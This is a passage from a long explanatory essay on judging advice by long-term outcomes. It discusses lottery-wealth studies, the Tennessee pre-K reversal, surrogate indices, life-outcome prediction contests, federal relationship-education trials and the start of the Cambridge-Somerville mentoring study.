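11.8 × 0.014 ≈ 0.17 SD, with a 95% interval from about −0.41 to 0.74

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a sizeable loss to a very large gain. The estimates are based on the assumption that each extra dollar has the same effect, which is doubtful for prizes this large. A more realistic assumption would still leave a small sample of 22 winners.

Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Some had won a scratch-card prize whose size depended on a second draw on television, and the researchers compared those who had faced the same odds but won different amounts. They also compared winners of a subscription lottery with non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. About 69% of the people they contacted replied, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries.

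Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 SD (95% interval 0.010 to 0.064), a small effect of about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and chance could explain them. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 SD.

The gain in life satisfaction did not fade. It was 0.058 SD per $100,000 among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey. Each player answered only once, so the study compares people who won at different times rather than tracking changes in any winner's satisfaction. It also has no data from the first five years after a win, so it could have missed a short-lived early rise. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that winners soon return to their earlier level of satisfaction. The gain probably lasted partly because winners still had some of the money. Earlier work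 by the same researchers found that winners spent it slowly and cut their working hours only modestly.

Small studies can also make an effect look delayed when it isn't. Lindqvist and colleagues rescaled the results of a British study by Apouey and Clark, in which the average prize was only $5,800. The gain in life satisfaction was 0.26 SD per $100,000 after one year and 1.37 SD after two. Taken at face value, the gain took two years to appear in full and was then 37 times as large as in Sweden. But each estimate had a standard error of more than 0.4, so the difference between them may be mostly noise.

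Ludwig and colleagues estimate that reducing a neighbourhood's poverty rate by 13 percentage points raised the American families' happiness as much as an extra $13,000 a year would have. They base this on the difference in happiness between richer and poorer people. In Sweden, money raised happiness only about a third as much as such differences suggest. If the same is true in the United States, it would have taken more than $13,000 a year to make the families as happy as a better neighbourhood did.

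### Preschool gains that turned into losses

The effect of Tennessee's state prekindergarten programme for four-year-olds changed sign over time. Vanderbilt University's *Latest pre-K program findings renew questions* (2022) describes a trial of 2,990 children from low-income families who applied for the school years 2009–10 and 2010–11. The sites had more applicants than places, so the researchers could choose at random which children were offered a place and which went on a waiting list.

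*Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* reports that, at the end of the prekindergarten year, children who attended the programme did better on a set of achievement tests than children who did not, so the programme looked like a success. By the end of kindergarten, the two groups were generally indistinguishable academically. At that point, evaluators would usually have called the programme harmless but ineffective.

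The results then got worse. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a statewide pre-kindergarten program on children's achievement and behavior*, found that children assigned to the programme had lower state test scores from third to sixth grade (roughly ages 8 to 12), with the widest gap in sixth grade. These children also had more disciplinary problems and worse attendance, and were more likely to receive special education services.

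The early tests covered only the 1,076 children whose parents agreed to them, while the later state records covered the wider group. The tests themselves also differed, so some of the reversal could reflect differences in which children were measured and how. The exact path from gain to loss is therefore uncertain, but these differences do not account for the later harm, which appeared in several kinds of school record.

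The trial also does not show that preschool in general is harmful, because the losses are relative to a mixture of home care and other preschools. About a third of the comparison children went to other programmes, such as private preschools or federal Head Start, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*.

### Predicting the late effect from early measures

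Most people who design advice can't wait 15 years to find out whether it works, but they can use a proxy outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining several proxies into a single prediction, called a surrogate index.

Let *W* be 1 for people who receive an offer and 0 for everyone else. *X* is what researchers know about people before the trial, *S* is the set of early measures, and *Y* is the late outcome. The method has three steps:

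1. In older data that include both early and late outcomes, estimate *h*(*s*, *x*), the average *Y* among people with early results *s* and background *x*.
2. Use *h* to predict the late outcome of everyone in the new trial.
3. Subtract the average prediction for people without the offer from the average for people with it.

Suppose a city offers help with settling in to half of 2,000 newcomers, chosen at random. A year later, researchers ask all 2,000 whether they have steady work and a close friend nearby. An older survey asked other newcomers the same questions and recorded how they rated their lives ten years later. For simplicity, this example ignores differences in the newcomers' backgrounds.

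| Situation after one year | Life evaluation after ten years, older survey | Offered help | Not offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and a friend | 7.5 | 45% | 35% |
| Work only | 6.8 | 25% | 25% |
| A friend only | 6.4 | 15% | 20% |
| Neither | 5.6 | 15% | 20% |

The predicted averages are

Offered: 0.45 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 6.8 + 0.15 × 6.4 + 0.15 × 5.6 = 6.875

Not offered: 0.35 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 6.8 + 0.20 × 6.4 + 0.20 × 5.6 = 6.725

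The index therefore predicts that the offer will raise life evaluations by 0.15 points after ten years, and the city has this prediction after one year.

The prediction depends on an assumption called surrogacy:

*Y* ⊥ *W* | *S*, *X*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same background and the same early results, those who got the offer must have the same distribution of late outcomes as those who did not, so the offer can affect the late outcome only through the early measures. The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the trial as in the older data. It might not be if, for example, a year of steady work predicted someone's future better in 1995 than it does now.

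Suppose the help with settling in included a loan, and the repayments lower people's life evaluations after ten years by 0.3 points on average, whatever their situation after one year. The true effect is then 0.15 − 0.30, or −0.15 points. The researchers could not detect this from either early question, and a larger trial would only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Tennessee shows how this could happen. Suppose researchers had used older school records in which children with higher scores at age five also had higher scores at twelve. Because the programme raised early scores, the index would have predicted a lasting gain. But early scores can predict later ones because they reflect things such as a stable home or a parent who reads aloud. A year of prekindergarten may raise the scores without changing those things. That would explain why the gain faded but not why it turned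 into a loss. To cause the loss, the programme must also have affected the children in some way that the early tests did not capture.

Moving to Opportunity allows a rough check of predictions against real outcomes. Chetty and colleagues scored each child's college by the average wages at age 31 of earlier students who had attended that college at age 20. Children who did not attend college got the average for people who had not been enrolled at that age. The score was meant to measure college quality, but it works like a surrogate index with one early measure. The table compares the score's predictions with the effects of the voucher offers on the wages that employers later reported.

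| Age at lottery and type of voucher | Effect predicted from college | Effect on actual wages |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13, experimental | +$687 | +$1,340 |
| Under 13, Section 8 | +$633 | +$687 |
| 13 to 18, experimental | −$883 | −$761 |
| 13 to 18, Section 8 | −$597 | −$1,049 |

The predictions have the right sign in all four rows, but the children's own earnings between 16 and 21 did not indicate the later gains. So a good proxy does not have to resemble the outcome it stands in for. Low earnings at 19 can mean that someone is struggling or that they are at university.

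The check is imprecise. The actual effects have standard errors of about $670 to $930, and they cover wages from age 24, while the predictions are for wages at age 31. Even so, for young children whose families were offered the experimental voucher, the gain predicted from the college score was only about half the actual gain. More than 80% of the children in that group did not go to college, and the score could not reflect any benefit they got from the move.

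## How far individual lives can be predicted

The housing and preschool trials measured average effects, but Ruth was deciding about only her own life. An adviser who knew enough about her might foresee which job would suit her, and would then hardly need averages. Researchers have mostly tried something easier, which is to predict how people's lives will go from information about their pasts, without estimating how much any particular choice mattered.

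### A contest to predict six outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest. The contest used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000, many with unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, interviewers had questioned the parents, teachers and children, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families.

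Competitors had to predict six outcomes for the families when the children were 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the child's main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took part in job training. Competitors saw these results for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on the other half. Valid entries came from 160 teams.

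The score was R-squared, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everybody. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

Even 0.2 is less impressive than it sounds, because R² compares squared errors. To compare ordinary errors, we have to take a square root:

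typical error / typical error from guessing the average = √(1 − R²)

With an R² of 0.20, the typical error is √0.80, or about 0.89, times the error from predicting the average for everyone, a reduction of only about 11%. If life evaluations have an SD of 2 points and were as predictable as the children's grades, a forecast of Ruth's life evaluation would typically miss by 1.8 points instead of 2. Halving the error would require an R² of 0.75.

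The organisers also compared the complex models with a simple one that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this simple model, and many were worse. Even the two entries whose predictions differed most were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much with the same data.

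### Hundreds of other outcomes

The organisers might by chance have chosen six outcomes that were unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the predictions were no better than guessing the average.

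| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 484 outcomes | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Grit, eviction, job loss or job training (Challenge) | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Grades or material hardship (Challenge) | 0.20 | 11% |
| Household income | 0.53 | 31% |
| Main carer married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 39% |

Outcomes that concerned only a parent were easier to predict than those that concerned only the teenager, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. The most predictable outcomes were mostly bodily measurements, such as height and weight, and circumstances that tend to persist. For household income, a model with a single variable did as well as the full procedure. Forecasts that rely on this persistence are least useful to people who want advice about a change. A model may predict Ruth's income well because most people's incomes stay near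 their earlier level, but that doesn't help her decide whether to give up her salary.

Cantrell and colleagues have so far analyzed only half of the families, and they did not test the newest kinds of model. Other researchers have tried those models on much larger sets of records.

### Lives as sequences of events

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) argues that accurate predictions are possible with detailed enough data. The researchers used Danish national registers, which record people's jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses day by day. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. It treats a life as a text in which each event is a sentence. They first trained it to fill in hidden parts of these texts and to recognise when events were out of order.

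The researchers then trained life2vec to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die in the four years from January 2016. They compared it with actuarial life tables, logistic regression and two other kinds of neural network. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones, and beat the other methods by 11%. It also predicted people's answers to four personality questions better than chance.

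The 0.41 can't be compared directly with the Challenge's 0.2 because the two scores are on different scales. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between yes-or-no predictions and what happened, while R² is closer to the square of a correlation. Squaring 0.41 gives about 0.17. This conversion is rough, partly because the Matthews coefficient depends on what share of the people tested died.

The prediction tasks also differ. Hospital records often contain warnings of a death in the next four years, and life2vec did better for people with more health events on record. The deaths it was least able to predict included two accidents and a heart attack. Predictions of how long people will live, made mainly from social and demographic data, are much worse. The best model in *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* had an R² of 0.013, and most of its forecasts fell between the ages of 76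 and 82.

The percentage of correct predictions would be even more misleading. Only 6% of the families in the Challenge's training data were evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. If that rate held for the other families, a forecaster who predicted no evictions would be right 94% of the time but have an R² of −0.06.

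### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A Dutch contest allows a fairer comparison, because different models had to predict the same outcome. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to use records up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams trained their models on register data for about 4 million people, while others used a survey with known outcomes for only 987.

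The contest used the F1 score, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who do have a child. A score of 1 is perfect. On the register data, a version of life2vec and a large language model that read people's records as text both scored 0.57. An older method based on decision trees scored 0.59. The decision-tree method correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one.

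The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1. Adjusted for this, the score was 0.63, about the same as for the registers. The survey data allowed similar accuracy with so few people mainly because the survey asked whether and when they intended to have a child. A model based on this question alone scored 0.64 before the adjustment, and only 38% of the survey entries scored higher.

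Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error came from luck. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, such as how quickly a couple conceived. Even with everything else known, a model could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. Reproductive luck therefore explains part of the error, and missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck must explain the rest.

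*LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. But a model that beats earlier ones can still make large errors. In the Dutch contest, the best register model scored three times as high as a simple demographic one and still missed more than a third of the births.

### Why predictions fail

To find out what the Challenge's models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many whose children had much better or worse grades than the best model predicted. They divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

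expected squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²]

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is everything the data record about a person, and *f*(*X*) is the prediction. The first part of the prediction error is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no method can remove it without different data. The second part, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average for people with those records.

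Some irreducible error comes from later events. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the last survey used for the predictions, her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella struggled at school and eventually dropped out. A smaller event affected Charles, who took online classes in the basement for one term and often played video games instead. He reported an average grade of 1.75 out of 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. After his mother moved him back upstairs, he got As.

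Other errors come from facts that the surveys missed or recorded crudely. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got the girl ready for school each morning. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. At nine, Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted an average of 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

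Learning error arises because there are too few cases. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Recording more facts can therefore reduce irreducible error while increasing learning error.

### What a long conversation could add

A chatbot could learn about Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights if the user mentioned them, and it could ask the user to clarify a vague answer. Free text does contain useful information about people. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports successful predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. However, cognition and education are closely related to how well someone writes, so the result may not carry over to predicting how happy someone will be in a new job.

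Suppose life evaluations have a variance of 4 (an SD of 2), and an adviser's forecasts have an average squared error of 3.6, or an R² of 0.10. Of this error, 1.0 comes from facts the adviser doesn't know, 2.2 from later events and 0.4 from having too few cases to learn from. If a long conversation revealed every missing fact without increasing the error from too few cases, the squared error would fall to 2.6 and R² would rise to 0.35. The typical error would fall only from 1.9 points to 1.6.

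An adviser cannot learn from a conversation that a user's parent will die in two years. It could respond to later events by talking to the user again, which would also shorten the period it had to predict. Learning error would be harder to reduce, because even millions of conversations about leaving a job are of little use for training forecasts unless the company that has them also knows how those people's lives went.

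The Dutch result is hard to apply to advice because the best predictor of future births was what people intended, and someone who asks whether to have a child may not have formed an intention yet. Predicting their choice also would not show which option they should choose.

### Predicting the difference a choice makes

The studies above predict how a life will go under whichever choice the person makes. Advice depends on how the outcomes of the choices would differ, and a model that accurately predicts how lives go can still be useless for predicting that difference.

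Suppose four people are thinking of leaving their jobs. Amir and Beth are in poor health, and Carla and Dev are in good health.

| | Life evaluation if they stay | If they leave | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Beth | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 8.0 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| Dev | 8.5 | 8.0 | −0.5 |

A model based only on health predicts 3.25 for Amir and Beth and 8.25 for Carla and Dev. Its predictions are never off by more than 0.25 points, whether they stay or leave, and its R² is 0.99 if all four stay. But it can't be used to advise any of them on whether to leave, because it predicts the same score for each person either way.

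An adviser can sometimes predict how much difference a choice will make without being able to predict the outcome. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges an extra 1% of a saver's money each year. Nobody can predict how much the saver will have in 20 years, because that depends on the markets. But an adviser can predict that the saver would have about 18% less in the more expensive fund than in the cheaper one, since 0.99 to the power of 20 is about 0.82.

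Effects are also harder to check than outcomes. Researchers never observe the counterfactual, so they cannot compute an R² for individual effects as they can for grades. *LifeSentence* presents its model as a way to explore "what-if" questions, but when the model continues a life history after a resignation, its output reflects what tended to happen to people who resigned rather than what resigning caused. Randomized trials can show how effects differ between groups, as Moving to Opportunity did for younger and older children.

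### Helping people without foresight

Lundberg and colleagues point out that prediction is often only a means to an end, and that decision makers should care more about whether their decisions improve outcomes. Advice can improve outcomes even if the adviser cannot predict how one person's future will differ from another's.

Suppose leaving a job would raise life evaluations by an average of 0.2 points for a group of undecided people, and the individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. An adviser who knows only the average recommends that everyone leave. If they all follow the advice, about 58% gain and 42% lose, but the group is on average 0.2 points better off than if everyone had stayed.

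An adviser who could partly predict individual effects would recommend leaving only to people with a positive forecast. If *m* is the average effect and *s* is the SD of the forecasts, here the square root of their R², the average gain is

*m* × Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s* × φ(*m*/*s*)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point.

| R² of the adviser's forecasts of individual effects | Average gain over everyone staying |
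|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.51 |

Even weak forecasts of individual effects would be useful, and perfect ones would more than double the benefit. But nobody knows what R² an adviser could achieve for decisions like Ruth's, and we can't infer it from the scores for grades, deaths and births. A trial could test whether tailoring advice helps by randomly assigning people to personalised or general advice and comparing how their lives go.

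## Relationship and marriage education followed for years

Researchers have run long trials of human help with relationships. In two of them, the US Department of Health and Human Services paid for classes for low-income couples, and researchers randomly chose which of about 11,400 couples could attend. The classes taught skills such as listening and arguing calmly. They did not recommend a decision, but the department hoped more couples would stay together.

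### What couples learn and how they rate it

Happy, lasting couples tend to communicate well and resolve their arguments, so psychologists designed courses to teach these skills. *The Long-Term Effects of Building Strong Families* (Wood, Moore and colleagues, 2012) describes one such programme for unmarried couples who were expecting a baby or had just had one. Couples met in groups, usually once a week, for a planned total of 30 to 42 hours. The sessions covered communication, conflict, affection, trust, parenthood and whether to marry. A coordinator also supported each couple and referred them to services such as child care or help finding work. The programme cost about $11,000 per couple, including some evaluation costs.

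The case for the classes was weaker than it looked. Happy couples may listen well because they are happy, so teaching unhappy couples to listen might achieve little. Earlier courses had improved relationships, but most participants were married and financially better off. Nine of 12 studies with low-income couples measured them before and after a course but had no comparison group.

Couples can also like a course that does not change their lives. OurRelationship is an online course that includes filmed examples of couples in difficulty and, usually, four 15-minute calls with a coach. *Design of Digital Mental Health Platforms for Family Member Cocompletion* summarises a trial in which 742 couples took OurRelationship, took another online course called ePREP, or joined a waiting list. Of the participants who rated the courses, 93% were satisfied and 96% would recommend them to a friend. Satisfaction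 was about equal for the two courses, so these immediate ratings would not help anyone choose between them.

### Unmarried parents three years later

Building Strong Families enrolled 5,102 couples at eight sites between 2005 and 2008, and offered the programme to half of them. Partners together earned about $20,500 a year. In 58% of the couples not yet married, both partners thought they would probably marry each other. Three years later, only 21% of couples in each group were married.

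Only 55% of couples offered the programme attended a group session, and those who did averaged 21 hours. The table gives results for all couples who answered the surveys, whether or not they attended, so most of the differences are intention-to-treat effects. The happiness figures are an exception, because they cover only couples who were still together.

| | Offered, 15 months | Not offered, 15 months | Offered, 36 months | Not offered, 36 months |
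|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in a relationship | 76.0% | 77.1% | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| Happiness with the relationship (0 to 10) | 8.37 | 8.32 | 8.29 | 8.30 |
| Father spends time with the child daily | 66.1% | 68.6% | 52.4% | 56.1% |
| Child has always lived with both parents | 50.3% | 49.4% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Mother's depressive symptoms (0 to 36) | 4.80 | 5.48 | 4.48 | 4.82 |

After three years, the programme had not improved relationships, and couples in both groups handled arguments about equally well. Couples offered the programme were slightly less likely to still be together, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The evidence for an effect on fathers' time with their children is a little stronger. At 15 months, mothers and fathers offered the programme had fewer depressive symptoms than those in the other group, by about 0.10 standard deviations,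 but by 36 months the differences had shrunk by at least half and could be due to chance.

Parents offered the programme also reported slightly fewer behaviour problems in their three-year-olds (0.08 SD). The difference was 0.14 SD at the four sites that also sent staff to families' homes to support their parenting and 0.02 SD at the other four, so the home visits are a more likely cause than the relationship classes.

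### Baltimore, Oklahoma City and Florida

The average hides large differences between sites. *Strengthening Unmarried Parents' Relationships* (Wood, McConnell and colleagues, 2010) reported the results at 15 months, when the program looked like a success in Oklahoma City and a failure in Baltimore. The table shows the share of couples who were still together.

| Site | 15 months, offered and not offered | 36 months, offered and not offered |
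|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 59% and 70% | 42% and 48% |
| Oklahoma City | 81% and 76% | 59% and 58% |
| Florida | No detectable difference | 55% and 67% |

In Oklahoma City, couples offered the programme were also happier together, more faithful and better at managing conflict at 15 months. Most of these gains had disappeared by 36 months. But 49% of the children in the programme group had always lived with both parents, compared with 41% in the comparison group.

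In Baltimore, 15% of women offered the programme reported a severe physical assault by a partner in the previous year, compared with 9% of women not offered it. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for the break-ups. In further analysis, the increase appeared only among couples in which at least one partner had described the relationship as "on-again-off-again" when they applied. The government suspended enrolment and paid for a safety assessment, and the programme then accepted only couples in which both partners called their relationship steady.

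At 36 months, the share of Baltimore couples still together was 6.6 percentage points lower among those offered the programme, with a 95% interval from roughly 15 points lower to 2 points higher. Wood and colleagues describe the harm as having faded by then, but the data are also consistent with no fading.

The losses in Florida are harder to attribute to chance. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be only about a 1% chance that at least one of the seven sites with usable final results would show a gap in break-ups as unlikely as Florida's. The equivalent figure for Oklahoma City's gain in children living with both parents is about 16%. (Wood and colleagues left Houston out of the final site results because 87% of couples offered the programme there replied, compared with 78% of those not offered it.) Florida and Baltimore used the same curriculum as three sites with little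 or no effect, so the curriculum alone does not explain their worse results.

An evaluator who stopped at 15 months might have copied Oklahoma City's programme, closed Baltimore's and left Florida's unchanged, although Florida's turned out to do the clearest harm to relationships.

### What happened to married couples

The department tested similar classes for low-income married parents in Supporting Healthy Marriage. The study randomly assigned 6,298 couples, according to the National Research Center on Hispanic Children & Families' *Supporting Healthy Marriage* (2020). MDRC's *Early Impacts from the Supporting Healthy Marriage Evaluation* describes a year of workshops and other activities, with staff who helped families find services and overcome obstacles to attending. Attendance was much higher than in Building Strong Families, with 83% of couples attending at least one session.

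After 12 months, couples offered the programme rated their relationships slightly better but were no more likely to still be married. The final survey, at 30 months, found much the same. *A Family Strengthening Program for Low Income Families*, from the National Resource Center for Healthy Marriage and Families, reports that the small gains in quality lasted more than a year after the programme ended. However, couples were no more likely to stay together, and their children were no better off. The Chronicle of Social Change adds that parents did not get better at raising their children together.

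The lasting gains count in the programme's favour, because the effects of many courses fade. But couples who have spent a year learning what good listening looks like may also rate their partners by a different standard. Co-parenting and the children's wellbeing did not improve, so a better rating may not mean a better family life.

Stanley and colleagues (2010) had a more dramatic result in a trial of PREP for Strong Bonds with US Army couples. *Post-9/11 Veterans and Their Partners Improve Mental Health Outcomes* describes the program as a 14-hour course that the military often teaches at weekend retreats led by chaplains. According to Wood and colleagues, one year after the course ended, couples who took it had a two-thirds lower risk of divorce than the comparison group.

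The number of divorces this represents depends on how common divorce was without the course. A two-thirds reduction would mean four fewer divorces per 100 couples if 6 in 100 comparison couples divorced within the year, and two fewer if 3 in 100 did. One year is too short to tell whether the course prevented those divorces or postponed them.

OurRelationship has promising early results too. *Optimizing Coaching During Web-Based Relationship Education for Low-Income Couples* reports that, in a trial of 300 couples, the course improved several measures of individual and relationship wellbeing by 0.15 to 0.69 SD compared with a waiting list. The later trial followed 742 couples for four months and lost only 13% of them. But four months is too short to show that a benefit lasts. Parents in Building Strong Families had fewer depressive symptoms at 15 months, and most of that gain had disappeared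 by 36 months.

Couples on a waiting list are also a weak comparison group, because they may put off working on their problems until the course starts. Once they take it, researchers can no longer use them to estimate what would have happened without it. An active control, such as an online course on another subject, would help with the delay by giving the comparison couples something similar to do.

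The government has continued to test such programmes. The Administration for Children and Families' *Effects of Two Healthy Marriage Programs for Low-Income Couples* (2019) evaluates two more, one run by a Bronx organisation that had taken part in Supporting Healthy Marriage. It also covers participants' jobs and careers, which matters because money troubles may stop couples from using what they learn. Its results are for about one year after enrolment. Oklahoma City's programme also looked good at that point, so these results do not show whether such gains last.

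### Did the classes fail the couples they were meant for?

Critics treated the results as evidence against relationship education in general. Psychotherapy Notes' *Major national study* said in its title that relationship education "doesn't help low-income parents". The Washington Times (2010) expected the early findings to strengthen the Obama administration's case for redirecting $111 million of federal marriage-education funding. The blog's title is close to correct about Building Strong Families, but it is too broad because the low-income married couples did report slightly better relationships.

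An estimated effect of zero stays zero after correcting for low attendance, which defenders can blame for the programme's results. In the 15-month survey, 61% of couples offered the programme said they had been to a relationship class, compared with 17% of the others. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by this difference of 0.44, as in Levitt's coin-toss study, gives an effect of attending about 2.3 times as large.

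It could still enlarge a small benefit that the trial had missed. For the constructive handling of arguments, a skill the classes taught directly, the 95% interval at three years runs from about −0.09 to 0.06 SD. Even the top of that range implies a gain of only about 0.14 SD for couples who attended because of the offer:

0.06 / 0.44 ≈ 0.14

Better attendance might therefore have revealed a small benefit, but probably not a large one. The site results are consistent with this, since San Angelo in Texas had almost the same attendance as Oklahoma City (71% versus 73%) but no detectable effect on relationships, although its sample was small.

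Wood and colleagues also looked separately at couples who attended at least half of the sessions. At 15 months, these couples were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to be living together than similar couples in the comparison group. But couples who break up early rarely finish a course together, so regular attendance may be a result of staying together as well as a cause. Mathematica's *The Long-Term Effects of Building Strong Families* reports little evidence of effects at the final follow-up, even among regular attenders.

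The three-year results of Building Strong Families give little support to another defence of the classes, that they help couples at higher risk and an average over everyone hides this. At 15 months, the programme had improved four of eight main relationship outcomes for couples in which both partners were African American, but at 36 months it had improved none of them. Planned comparisons by age, fathers' earnings, children from other relationships and initial relationship quality also found no group with a strong pattern of effects at three years. In Baltimore, where couples were the least committed to begin with, the classes appear to have done harm.

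The classes may work better for couples who are already committed. Wood and colleagues suggest that people who doubt their partner's commitment are less willing to put effort into new habits. This could explain the better results for married couples, but those couples also differed in income and in how often they had children from earlier relationships. Comparing separate trials cannot show which difference mattered.

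### A couple who are better off apart

Both federal programmes counted staying together as a success. Suppose Tanya and Luis, who have a baby son, argue about money most nights. In the classes they learn to discuss it calmly, and discover that Luis wants to move back to his home town but Tanya will never move there. They separate. Three years later, their lives might compare like this.

| | If they had stayed together | After separating |
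|---|---|---|
| Tanya's life evaluation | 4 | 7 |
| Luis's life evaluation | 5 | 6 |
| Days a week their son sees his father | 7 | 2 |
| Arguments their son hears each week | 5 | 0 |

This couple would count as a failure in the trial, though both adults are better off and the classes taught them what the classes were meant to teach. The result for their son is less clear, because he hears no arguments but sees much less of his father.

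Real separations can also turn out well. Divorced men in the German panel eventually rated their lives above their usual level, and in Levitt's coin-toss study the estimated effect of breaking up on happiness was positive but unreliable. Wood and colleagues suggest that Building Strong Families may have helped some couples recognise a hostile relationship and leave it sooner.

If most of the extra separations had ended bad relationships, the people offered the programme should have become safer or less depressed. At three years, 8.5% of mothers offered the programme reported a severe assault by a partner, compared with 7.0% of the others. This is the opposite of the expected difference, though it could be due to chance. The remaining difference in depressive symptoms was small and uncertain. Some separations may well have ended bad relationships, but there is no sign in the averages that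 this was the main effect.

There is some evidence for a less welcome explanation, that men may have withdrawn because they felt unable to do what the classes asked of them. Many couples remembered the classes as telling fathers to "step up". In Baltimore, fathers offered the programme were more likely than other fathers to blame a break-up on themselves, especially on their money problems, drug use or trouble with the law, even though their earnings, arrests and drug use were no worse.

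In Florida, where the extra break-ups were most common, 50% of fathers in the programme group spent time with their child every day, compared with 61% in the comparison group. But the families were not detectably poorer, and the children had no more behaviour problems. Three years of data are not enough to tell whether those children lost something important.

Counting couples who stay together can also hide large effects. If the classes saved five good relationships in every hundred and ended five bad ones, ten couples would be better off, but the share still together would not change. It would also stay the same if the classes ended five good relationships and prolonged five bad ones, leaving ten couples worse off. A trial of AI relationship advice that counted only break-ups could not distinguish these cases.

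Asking couples how happy they are together does not solve the problem, because couples who have separated cannot answer. Suppose that, of ten couples, six rate their relationship 9, two rate it 7 and two rate it 3, for an average of 7.4. If a course leads the two unhappiest couples to separate, the average for the remaining eight rises to 8.5, although none of those eight is any happier. To find out whether the separations were good for people, researchers would need to ask all 20 partners about their lives, including the four who separated.

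## Career guidance and mentoring judged by later work and life

Relationship classes last for weeks or months, while a mentor may advise the same young person for years. A trial of this kind of mentoring began in Massachusetts in 1939, and researchers have followed the boys who took part into old age.

### Five years with a counsellor

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, was appalled by how many young men returned to crime after leaving a reformatory. He wanted to reach boys before they got into serious trouble and find out whether this worked. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes how his team set up the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study. Schools, welfare agencies, churches and the police referred boys from working-class areas of the two cities. The team included similar numbers of "average" and "difficult" boys so that taking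 part would not label anyone a delinquent.

Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and their father's occupation, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor, except in a few cases, mainly to keep brothers in the same group. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to attend church and summer camps, and advised their families. The other boys received no special services.

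Wartime shortages forced the team to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942. They chose which boys to drop from the programme partly by how well each boy cooperated with his counsellor, and when they dropped a boy, they also dropped his match. If they kept the more cooperative boys, the cut should have made the programme look better than it was, because nobody could select the matched boys in the same way.

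### Warm memories and worse outcomes

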